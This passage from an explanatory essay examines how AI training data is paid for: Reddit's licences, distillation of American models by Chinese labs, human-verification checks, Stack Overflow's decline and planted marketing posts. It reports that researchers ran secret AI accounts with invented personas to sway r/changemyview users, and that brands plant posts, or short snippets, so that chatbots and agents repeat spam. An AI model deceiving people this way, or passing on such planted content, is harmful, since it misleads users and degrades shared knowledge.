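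Academic groups that respect opt-outs are the closest evidence of what happens to developers that can't use restricted conversations at all. They are far behind the leading developers, but they also have a tiny fraction of the compute, and small experiments that isolate the effect of excluding opted-out sites mostly found modest losses. A well-funded developer that reached the frontier without restricted conversations would be much better evidence, but none is known to have tried.

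Chinese developers have no known licences with American forums, and China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. Yet the best Chinese models are only months behind the frontier. This may be partly because they were trained on the answers of models whose developers had already collected, and sometimes paid for, the underlying text.

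### Distillation as a way around the fee

In distillation, a developer asks a strong "teacher" model questions and trains a weaker "student" model on the answers. Suppose OpenAI's model has learned from a Reddit thread that a certain dishwasher's pump tends to fail after five years. Another developer asks that model about the dishwasher's error code and trains its own model on the answer. The student learns about the pump, although its developer never collected the thread or paid Reddit.

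Extracting data from another company's model can be very cheap. Anthropic says MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, according to Denain and Wu. If the average answer was 2,000 tokens long and MiniMax paid $15 per million tokens, a common price for a leading model's output in 2025, the answers cost about $390,000. Answers ten times as long would have cost $3.9 million, less than a tenth of what Google pays Reddit each year.

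In September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), says the companies took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies say distillation is the core of the companies' strategy and that it greatly shortened development and cut its cost. They also call DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training a model misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

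In their advisory, the agencies name the models each company used, but some details are puzzling. They list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, although Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until September 2025. DeepSeek published later versions of its models, which may account for the discrepancy, but the agencies don't explain it.

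Reuters later found evidence of distillation in more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026). In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and built 10,750 examples in two languages to further train an Alibaba model. They published their method, which suggests they didn't regard it as theft.

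Chinese officials took a similar view when US officials raised the issue at talks in Chengdu in July. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to build competing ones.

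Sources disagree about how much distillation helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Denain and Wu looked for evidence of it in the companies' budgets. A company that copies others should need fewer experiments, so its final training runs should take a larger share of its research compute. MiniMax's share was more than twice OpenAI's, but it fell to 12.2% without its video models, and Z.ai's share was only slightly higher than OpenAI's. The comparison is inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error.

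Most of the skills on the agencies' list, such as programming, mathematics and step-by-step reasoning, differ greatly from forum conversation. However, Alibaba is also accused of copying customer service dialogue, and DeepSeek of copying creative writing. Distillation also cannot replace Reddit's new posts, because a student model can acquire only information that its teacher model already contains. It therefore saves a developer some of the cost of training data but little of the cost of grounding.

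Distillation isn't a secure way to reach the frontier either. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. The US agencies have also advised American companies to detect suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, which would make distilled data less reliable.

American developers now make much the same complaint about their models' answers that Reddit makes about its users' posts. Their contract claims should be easier to prove, because anyone with an account has accepted their terms. But a competitor can still copy text much faster than its source can stop it, and a court in California has little power over a company in Beijing.

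Some developers start from a finished model instead of training one from scratch. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, notes that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models, whose parameters anyone can download. A startup that does this benefits from the training data without buying any. It can build a good product, but it starts out behind the best closed models.

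### What it would cost to pay the writers

Licence fees go to platforms, not to the people who write on them. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) calculated what training data would cost if developers had to pay people to write it from scratch. They assumed that people type 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries.

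The estimates use deliberately low figures. On these assumptions, writing the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560, while the publisher spent $32 million on its 15th edition, not counting printing. Even with these low figures, for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, writing the training data would have cost at least ten times as much as training the model. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and about 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3.

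Their method also gives a price for Reddit's archive. If its 27 billion posts and comments average 30 words, they contain 810 billion words, which would take 450 million hours to type:

$$\frac{27 \text{ billion} \times 30 \text{ words}}{1{,}800 \text{ words per hour}} \times \$3.85 \approx \$1.7 \text{ billion}$$

That is almost ten times the $180 million that Google would pay under a three-year contract. At $3.85 an hour, typing the 4 billion items that users write in a year would cost about $257 million, nearly twice Reddit's other revenue for 2025. So even if Reddit paid its users all of its licensing income, they would earn well under $3.85 an hour.

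A newcomer could not afford training data at this rate. The academic team behind the Apertus models trained on 15 trillion tokens, which would cost about $24 billion. Kandpal and Raffel compared the cost of ten companies' datasets with their yearly revenue. For eight companies, the data would have cost more than 10% of revenue, and for three it would have cost more than their entire revenue. They conclude that only the wealthiest companies could afford to pay even these low wages.

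The comparison with revenue somewhat exaggerates the burden, because a company can use a dataset for several models over several years. Several companies could also share the cost of writing it. And the people who wrote the original conversations might charge less than it would cost to commission new ones. The person who explained the pump problem had already written the reply for free, and might accept a few cents, or nothing, for letting a model learn from it.

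High prices would also change how developers train models. Kandpal and Raffel cite earlier work showing that a model can be trained on the same text four times with little loss of quality. They suggest looking for the cheapest combination of data and computing power, rather than treating data as free. A developer that had to pay for each token would buy fewer, better tokens and train on each one more times.

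### Would free use keep the field open?

Cost is one of the main arguments against making developers pay everyone whose work they train on. According to Jurcys and Fenwick, President Trump said in 2025 that a successful AI program couldn't pay for everything it read because "it's not doable". Supporters of this view add that the United States would lose ground to China if its developers had to negotiate thousands of licences. In March 2026, the White House said it considered training to be fair use but recommended that Congress leave the question to the courts. It also suggested that Congress look into voluntary licensing. A bipartisan Senate bill from 2025 would instead make developers liable for training on works without explicit consent.

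Kandpal and Raffel support payment but acknowledge the objection that requiring it could strengthen monopolies, since small companies and research groups couldn't afford it. The budgets of MiniMax and Z.ai support this objection for any developer charged Google's price. A rule requiring consent would be even harder on newcomers, because a platform could refuse a small developer or take a year to reply.

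But free use also favors large companies. If everyone can use the same public text, the companies with the most computing power to train on it and the most users to serve have the advantage. A ruling that made all scraping legal would give a startup Reddit's public threads, but not private data such as YouTube's viewing records or ChatGPT's logs. It would also give platforms more reason to move their posts behind a login.

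This reply is right about the frontier, where waiving the fees for ten licences would save a newcomer $600 million but leave it with a $3 billion compute bill. But a developer that needs less compute would still be much better off with free data, and a large company's advantage in chips doesn't justify giving it an advantage in data too.

How developers pay therefore matters at least as much as whether they have to pay. Kandpal and Raffel suggest royalties, which would give contributors a percentage of a model's revenue. Suppose a collective licence for all ten platforms cost 2% of revenue. Anthropic, with about $4.5 billion of revenue in 2025, would have paid about $90 million. MiniMax would have paid about $1.4 million at its rate of revenue that year, and a company with no revenue would have paid nothing.

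Platforms might well reject those terms. To collect $600 million from Anthropic in 2025, they would have needed 13% of its revenue. Revenue is also hard to define for a company like Google, which uses AI to sell advertising as well as subscriptions. An organisation that negotiates for every large forum could use its power to raise prices, so a court or regulator might have to supervise its rates.

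A law could set the price through a compulsory licence, which requires copyright owners to allow a use in return for a fixed payment. Owners then couldn't turn a new developer away or sell exclusive rights to its rival. This would work better for news and books than for forums. Reddit's users own most of what they write, so the copyright payment would belong to them, and Reddit could still charge separately for access to its feed.

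Public datasets would help the smallest developers most. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas argue that free collections also hold down commercial prices, because buyers can use them instead. Kandpal and Raffel mention two built from conversations, OpenAssistant Conversations and WildChat, whose contributors agreed to share their exchanges with chatbots. A government or foundation could pay a platform to release an older part of its archive on similar terms and let users withdraw their posts. Reddit might accept a fairly low price for threads from 2015, which large developers already have. It would probably want much more for new threads, and a small company whose chatbot needs them would still have to negotiate.

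## How data sales change what platforms want users to write

A platform funded by advertising wants posts that keep people reading. Once it also sells data, it gains from posts that AI developers will pay for, which tend to be recent, specific, written by humans and ranked by other readers. The dishwasher thread suits both businesses, because appliance makers want to reach people who are choosing between a repair and a new machine. In its July 2026 earnings call, Reddit said that shopping conversations were growing 40% a year and that it had begun testing advertisements that match products from shops' catalogues to those conversations.

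Other posts suit one business much better than the other. The ratings in this table are rough judgements, not measurements.

| What a user posts | Value for advertising | Value for data licences |
|---|---|---|
| First-hand account of a repair | High, if readers are about to buy something | High |
| New answer to an old question | Low, unless many people see it | High, especially for grounding |
| Long argument about politics | High, if people keep coming back | Some, as an example of how people disagree |
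| Joke or meme | High | Low |
| Short video | High | Low for a model that learns from text |
| Popular story written by a chatbot | High, until readers stop trusting the site | Low or negative |

### How strong the licensing motive can be

Reddit gets at most about 5% of its revenue from licensing and nearly all the rest from advertising. Users added roughly a billion posts and comments in the third quarter of 2026. That works out at about 85 cents of advertising revenue per item, and less than 5 cents from licensing and all other non-advertising sources combined.

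Suppose a new rule would make Reddit's data better but its site less entertaining. If the rule cost Reddit 1% of its advertising revenue, or $8.5 million a quarter, other revenue would have to rise by about 18% to make up for it. Few rules about what people write could raise it that much. With a fixed annual fee, better posts bring in no extra licence income until the contract comes up for renewal.

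Reddit has a stronger motive to encourage writing that data buyers value when its licensing contracts are up for renewal. If better data persuaded buyers to pay twice as much, Reddit would gain about $190 million a year, enough to justify losing about 6% of its advertising revenue. Payment per use would also strengthen the motive, because Reddit would earn money each time a chatbot drew on a useful answer. For now, though, a change that hurt advertising would be hard to explain by licensing alone. Most of Reddit's changes help both businesses, so it is hard to tell which one motivated them.

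### Checking that users are human

In April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview, a subreddit where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion, revealed that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly been using AI to take part. The researchers ran 13 accounts. One claimed to be a rape victim and another a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university said it was investigating and that the results would not be published. The bots were reportedly better than people at changing users' minds, but Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out that they could invent personal experiences, while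 honest users could not. The experiment may therefore have measured the advantage of lying as much as the model's skill.

The researchers wanted to study persuasion and had no evident interest in Reddit's data business. But their method damages what data buyers pay for. A developer that collected one of these threads could not have known that the first-hand experience in it was made up.

Soon afterwards, Huffman said Reddit would begin asking whether its users were human, to "keep Reddit human and to meet evolving regulatory requirements", as Social Media Today quotes him. The details followed on 25 March 2026. Registered bots that follow Reddit's rules now get an "App" label. Other accounts have to prove that a person is behind them only if they behave suspiciously, for example by writing too fast. Accounts that fail may face restrictions, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some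 accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*.

Reddit prefers passkeys, login credentials stored on a person's own device. Using one normally requires a physical action, such as touching a sensor. According to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026), a passkey suggests that a human was present, but one human could use it for many accounts. Reddit is also considering World ID, a service backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman that scans people's faces and eyes to confirm that each is a different person. Reddit would ask for government identification only where the law requires it.

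Huffman said the labels were needed because people should know when they are talking to a machine, Social Media Today reported. Reddit had also seen its competitor Digg shut down earlier that month after failing to contain bots, according to PYMNTS's *Reddit Wants Users to Prove They Are Human*.

Others have suggested commercial motives for the policy. PPC Land first linked it to the quality of Reddit's advertising, then corrected its article to say that the announcement didn't affect the advertising business. It also quoted a member of a forum for Reddit's shareholders, who wrote that "the entire value of Reddit data" lies in human opinions. The comment is a reasonable inference about why Reddit's owners should care, but it isn't evidence of why Reddit acted.

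Reddit's treatment of AI-written text suggests that data buyers were not its main concern. Reddit allows people to write posts with AI, although each subreddit can forbid it. Huffman called such writing "annoying" but expected it to become an ordinary way to communicate. Data buyers care whether a person wrote the text, while advertisers care whether a person sees the page, which someone pasting in a chatbot's answer still does. Checking that a person is behind the account, but not whether they wrote the post, therefore suits advertising better than data sales. The policy also has a practical explanation, because Reddit can test for a passkey much more reliably than it can detect AI writing.

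Huffman openly listed protecting data among four reasons for the plan to make Reddit a mainly logged-in site, and wrote that access to the archive "has to be intentional", according to Rijo (2026), in *Reddit plans to make logins the norm*.

Many users welcomed the labels but disliked the checks, and several said they would leave if Reddit made identification compulsory. Some feared the system would mistake them for bots. One said she had lost an Instagram account that way, even after sending videos of herself. Others worried about malicious reports, since Reddit plans to treat user reports as a sign that an account is automated. A group could then report people whose opinions it disliked and force them to prove they were human.

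### Where to post, what to translate and what to keep

Reddit has also made it easier to find the right community for a post. This helps data buyers, because a question about a dishwasher is easier for them to select and more likely to get a good answer in a home repair subreddit than in a general one. But Huffman presented the change to investors as part of an effort to turn occasional visitors into daily users. The same effort includes games and videos in comments, which are of little use for training a model on text.

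**Machine translation** has even less to do with licensing. Reddit translates existing posts so that it will "have content to show" new users in other countries, as Huffman put it. A translated thread adds no new experience to the archive, and a developer that wants Hungarian conversation would have to filter it out. Translation may eventually help licensing if it attracts Hungarian speakers who write their own posts.

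Reddit's recommendation system considers only posts from the past week. Huffman wants it to show older ones too, such as parenting advice and book reviews, because much of the archive doesn't go out of date. He expects a better feed to bring people back more often. Showing old threads could also attract new replies to them, which would make the archive more useful for grounding, although he didn't give that as a reason.

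Reddit Answers, a search tool that uses Google's Gemini, replies to questions with summaries of Reddit threads. CJR suggests that Reddit may have launched it in response to losing traffic to AI search. Huffman told investors that people "don't want a summary of Reddit", but this tool provides one. Unlike a summary on Google, it keeps the reader on Reddit's site, where the company plans to show advertisements beside the answers. This matters less to the person who explained the pump problem, because someone who reads a summary on Reddit may be no more likely to upvote the original reply than someone who reads it on Google.

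Users who object to data sales can try to withdraw their posts, but this takes work. Commenters on *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026), a post on the technology news site Slashdot, complained that Reddit has no button for deleting everything and that closing an account leaves its posts in place. One commenter said that privacy advocates recommend overwriting each comment with nonsense before deleting it, which might look like bot behaviour.

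Keeping old posts preserves the archive Reddit sells, but it also helps other readers. Another commenter on the same page pleaded with people not to delete their posts, because they had repeatedly tracked down the answer to a technical problem and found that its author had overwritten it. Reddit also requires licensees to stop using posts that users have removed, so its licences don't simply give it a reason to prevent deletion.

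Licensing is most clearly linked to what people write in the case of Reddit, which wants AI products to send it new contributors. In the renewal talks, Reddit proposed that Google encourage people to join Reddit's forums so that they would write posts for future models to learn from. Huffman said in July 2026 that Reddit wanted more than clicks from its partners: "We want users into the Reddit ecosystem". A chatbot that can't find an answer about a new dishwasher could, for example, offer to post the question in a suitable subreddit. This would help both of Reddit's businesses and give the developer an answer it couldn't get from its own users' chats.

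### Why people stopped writing on Stack Overflow

A platform can't sell new conversations if people stop having them. Stack Overflow's activity fell sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. To estimate how much of the fall ChatGPT had caused, a 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with platforms whose users had limited access to ChatGPT. Within six months of the release, Stack Overflow's activity was about 25% lower than expected from that comparison, according to *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026).

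The comparison matters because Stack Overflow might have declined anyway. Suppose it fell from 100 questions to 70 while the other platforms fell from 100 to 93. Without ChatGPT, one would expect Stack Overflow to have fallen to 93 as well, so the effect of ChatGPT is the drop from 93 to 70, or about 25%. The method assumes that nothing else affected only Stack Overflow during those months.

Licensing can't explain this drop, because the six months ended in May 2023, only weeks after Stack Overflow's chief executive first said it would charge AI developers. Its deals with Google and OpenAI came in 2024. Traffic has continued to fall steeply since then. Some people may have left later because of the deals, but being able to get immediate answers from a chatbot is enough reason to stop posting programming questions on the site.

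Something similar happened to Tailwind CSS, a free tool for designing web pages. Downloads kept rising while public questions about it fell. Its creator said that visits to its documentation were down about 40% since early 2023 and that revenue was down nearly 80%. People were using the tool more and reading about it less, presumably because AI models were writing the code for them.

Reddit's programming communities didn't suffer a drop comparable to Stack Overflow's, according to research by Burtch and colleagues (2024) that *Good Question!* (2026) describes. The suggested explanation is that their members have stronger social ties. Stack Overflow encouraged people to ask a precise question, get an answer and leave. A chatbot can replace most of that, but it is a poorer replacement for conversation between people who know each other. If this explanation is right, chatbots will tend to remove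 the simplest factual questions from forums first and leave more of the personal and argumentative ones.

The effect of training is harder to isolate, but there is some evidence from Unsplash, a site where photographers share free pictures. Peukert and colleagues (2024) found that contributors uploaded less, and left the site at higher rates, after their photographs had gone into an AI training dataset. So people can react to the use of their work as well as to a convenient substitute for the site. Photographers may react more strongly than people who write comments, because many hope to earn money or a reputation from their pictures, and an image generator could compete with them directly.

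There has been no such clear decline on Reddit. Its users wrote about 10.9 million posts and comments a day in December 2024, or a billion a quarter. In July 2026, Reddit said it had added another billion since the first quarter. These figures are too rounded to rule out a modest fall, and they may include more automated posts than before. But in the two years after Reddit signed its licences, activity there did not fall anything like as much as it did at Stack Overflow.

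Forums and chatbots could still weaken each other. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) warns of a cycle in which people contribute less because AI answers their questions, models get worse for lack of new data, and people have even less reason to take part. The last step may not follow, because people might return to the forums if chatbots became less useful. The cycle also seems less dangerous for programming, where developers can test synthetic answers, than for knowledge such as which pumps fail.

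In theory, contributors could use this dependence to bargain, a power researchers have called "data leverage". But a single person who stops posting has none, and *Good Question!* concludes that those who depend on contributors currently have power over them. People already have less reason to visit a forum when other services reuse its content.

### Posts written for chatbots to repeat

Reddit's reputation for honest advice makes it a good place to plant fake recommendations. Deccan Chronicle's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes stealth marketing by brands that want ChatGPT and Gemini to mention them. A company that sells dishwasher pumps could use one account to ask about a broken dishwasher and another to praise its own pump. A chatbot searching for current advice might then find the thread and present the praise as an ordinary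 owner's recommendation.

In May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs, announced that they would ban new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy, two extremely popular subjects there. They said companies were using the forum to influence AI answers (Koebler, 2026, *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*). The ban keeps out hidden advertising, but it also keeps out genuine accounts of side effects, which would have been useful to readers and data buyers.

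Manipulating an answer may take very little text, and it can work quickly. In another report, Koebler quoted researchers who found that a 13-word snippet on a site such as Reddit or Wikipedia could fairly consistently make AI agents produce spam or scams. According to The Next Web's *Reddit fights AI marketing ‘slop’ with its own AI*, Shanzila Ahmed, who runs the marketing agency ReachLLM, said she had got clients' posts into ChatGPT within a day, and when Reddit later removed some of them, she kept posting.

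The reward depends on how often chatbots use Reddit. In October 2025, Reddit supplied 6.3% of the citations in Perplexity's answers, 2.3% in Google's AI Overviews and 1.2% in ChatGPT's, making it the first or second most cited source in each, according to Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* (2025). The figures come from Profound, a company that helps brands appear in AI answers and so benefits when brands worry about whether they do.

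Developers can change that reward quickly. Willison reported data from the company Promptwatch showing that in August 2026 the share of ChatGPT's searches directed at Reddit jumped from below 0.5% to between 16% and 17%. Ten days later, ChatGPT seemed to be using Reddit less again. The data covered only the questions Promptwatch tracked, but a marketer who had spent months planting posts could evidently gain or lose most of the benefit in a week.

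Licences probably aren't the main cause of planted posts, since marketers would also target a site that chatbots scraped for free. But a licensed live feed can carry a planted post to a chatbot faster than an occasional crawl would. If Reddit's fee came to depend on how often AI answers cited it, planted posts that chatbots repeated would earn Reddit money until buyers noticed. Such a contract would need to exclude citations of posts that Reddit later removed as spam.

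Reddit now uses language models to look for coordinated praise and other signs of fake accounts. It said these systems caught 25,000 spammy posts and comments a day in early 2026, about 0.2% of what its users write. *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company also blocks 23 million views of spam and cancels nearly 2 million fake votes a day. The fake votes may matter to data buyers out of proportion to their number, because developers use votes to choose threads and to train reward models.

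Reddit also reported that users' exposure to spam had fallen by 20%, but sources disagree on whether the comparison is with the previous quarter (Chen) or the previous year (The Next Web). The figure also depends on how much spam Reddit identified. Volunteer moderators still made more than half of all removals in the second half of 2025, so the quality of the data Reddit sells depends heavily on unpaid work.

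### How much of the text is machine-written

An analysis of 982,000 Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024 estimated that AI had written about 2.5% of them. The same research put the share at roughly 40% on Quora and the blogging site Medium, according to *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025). Reddit's moderators and voters may account for part of the gap. Subreddits began introducing rules against AI writing soon after ChatGPT appeared, and voters can quickly push a generic answer below a more personal one.

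The Reddit estimate is probably lower than the share of posts written with AI today. Almost half of the period it covers was before ChatGPT's release or in the first few months after, when few people used AI to write posts. On the other hand, detectors make mistakes, which matter most when the true share is small. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human posts, about 1 percentage point of a 2.5% estimate is human posts counted as AI-written.

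*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) corrects for such errors in a survey of the whole web. It estimates that in August 2026, about one in four pages open to crawlers contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. The share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the previous two years. Even if Reddit has far less AI text than the web as a whole, it could still have much more than it did in 2024.

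This should make an archive of reliably human writing more valuable, particularly the part from before ChatGPT's release. But the large developers already have Reddit's older threads, so Reddit can only sell them new text, and it can't easily prove that people wrote it.

### Paying or crediting the people who write

Licence money could encourage people to keep contributing. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) argues that open licensing terms and proper attribution could recognise contributors' work, while secretive deals risk making them feel exploited. Some people resent the present arrangement. One Slashdot commenter said nobody should trust Reddit with identity data because it had already sold everyone's posts. Another had known for years that the posts were training a robot and liked the idea, believing they would make the robot better.

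Paying everyone equally for each item would be a poor way to get good data. Reddit's other revenue for 2025 would have covered only about 3.5 cents per item. At $15 per million tokens, a chatbot can write a 40-token comment for 0.06 cents, so someone could spend a dollar on generated comments and collect about $58. To prevent this, Reddit would have to check identities much more strictly. It would probably also need people's names to pay them, and many users write candidly only because they are anonymous.

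Small payments might also make helping people feel like very badly paid work. The person who replaced the dishwasher pump wrote about it to help a stranger, and might see the same reply differently if offered 3.5 cents for it.

Paying for particular answers would avoid some of these problems. A developer could list questions its chatbot keeps getting wrong, and Reddit could offer $20 for a first-hand answer that experienced members of the subreddit confirm. One per cent of Reddit's other revenue for 2025 would have paid for 70,000 such answers. The payments would still attract cheats, but people could check 70,000 answers far more easily than 4 billion posts. They would not compensate the people who wrote the existing archive.

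*From Competition to Collaboration* is sceptical of simple incentives and data prices. This is partly because forums and AI companies often exchange things other than money, and neither knows exactly what the other has. A forum might value new members more than a fee, while only the developer knows which questions its model can't answer. Giving communities more control may matter as much as payment. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* expects platforms to do better if moderators and users help set the rules on AI, but notes that they get little practical support for the rules they already enforce.

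Credit costs much less than payment and can bring readers back to the thread. Stack Overflow's contributors already have a right to credit under their licence. Like payment per use, credit suits grounding much better than training. On Reddit it can also be unwelcome. Someone who explained how to fix a dishwasher may enjoy seeing their username in a chatbot's answer, but may not want the attention if they also wrote about an addiction under that username.
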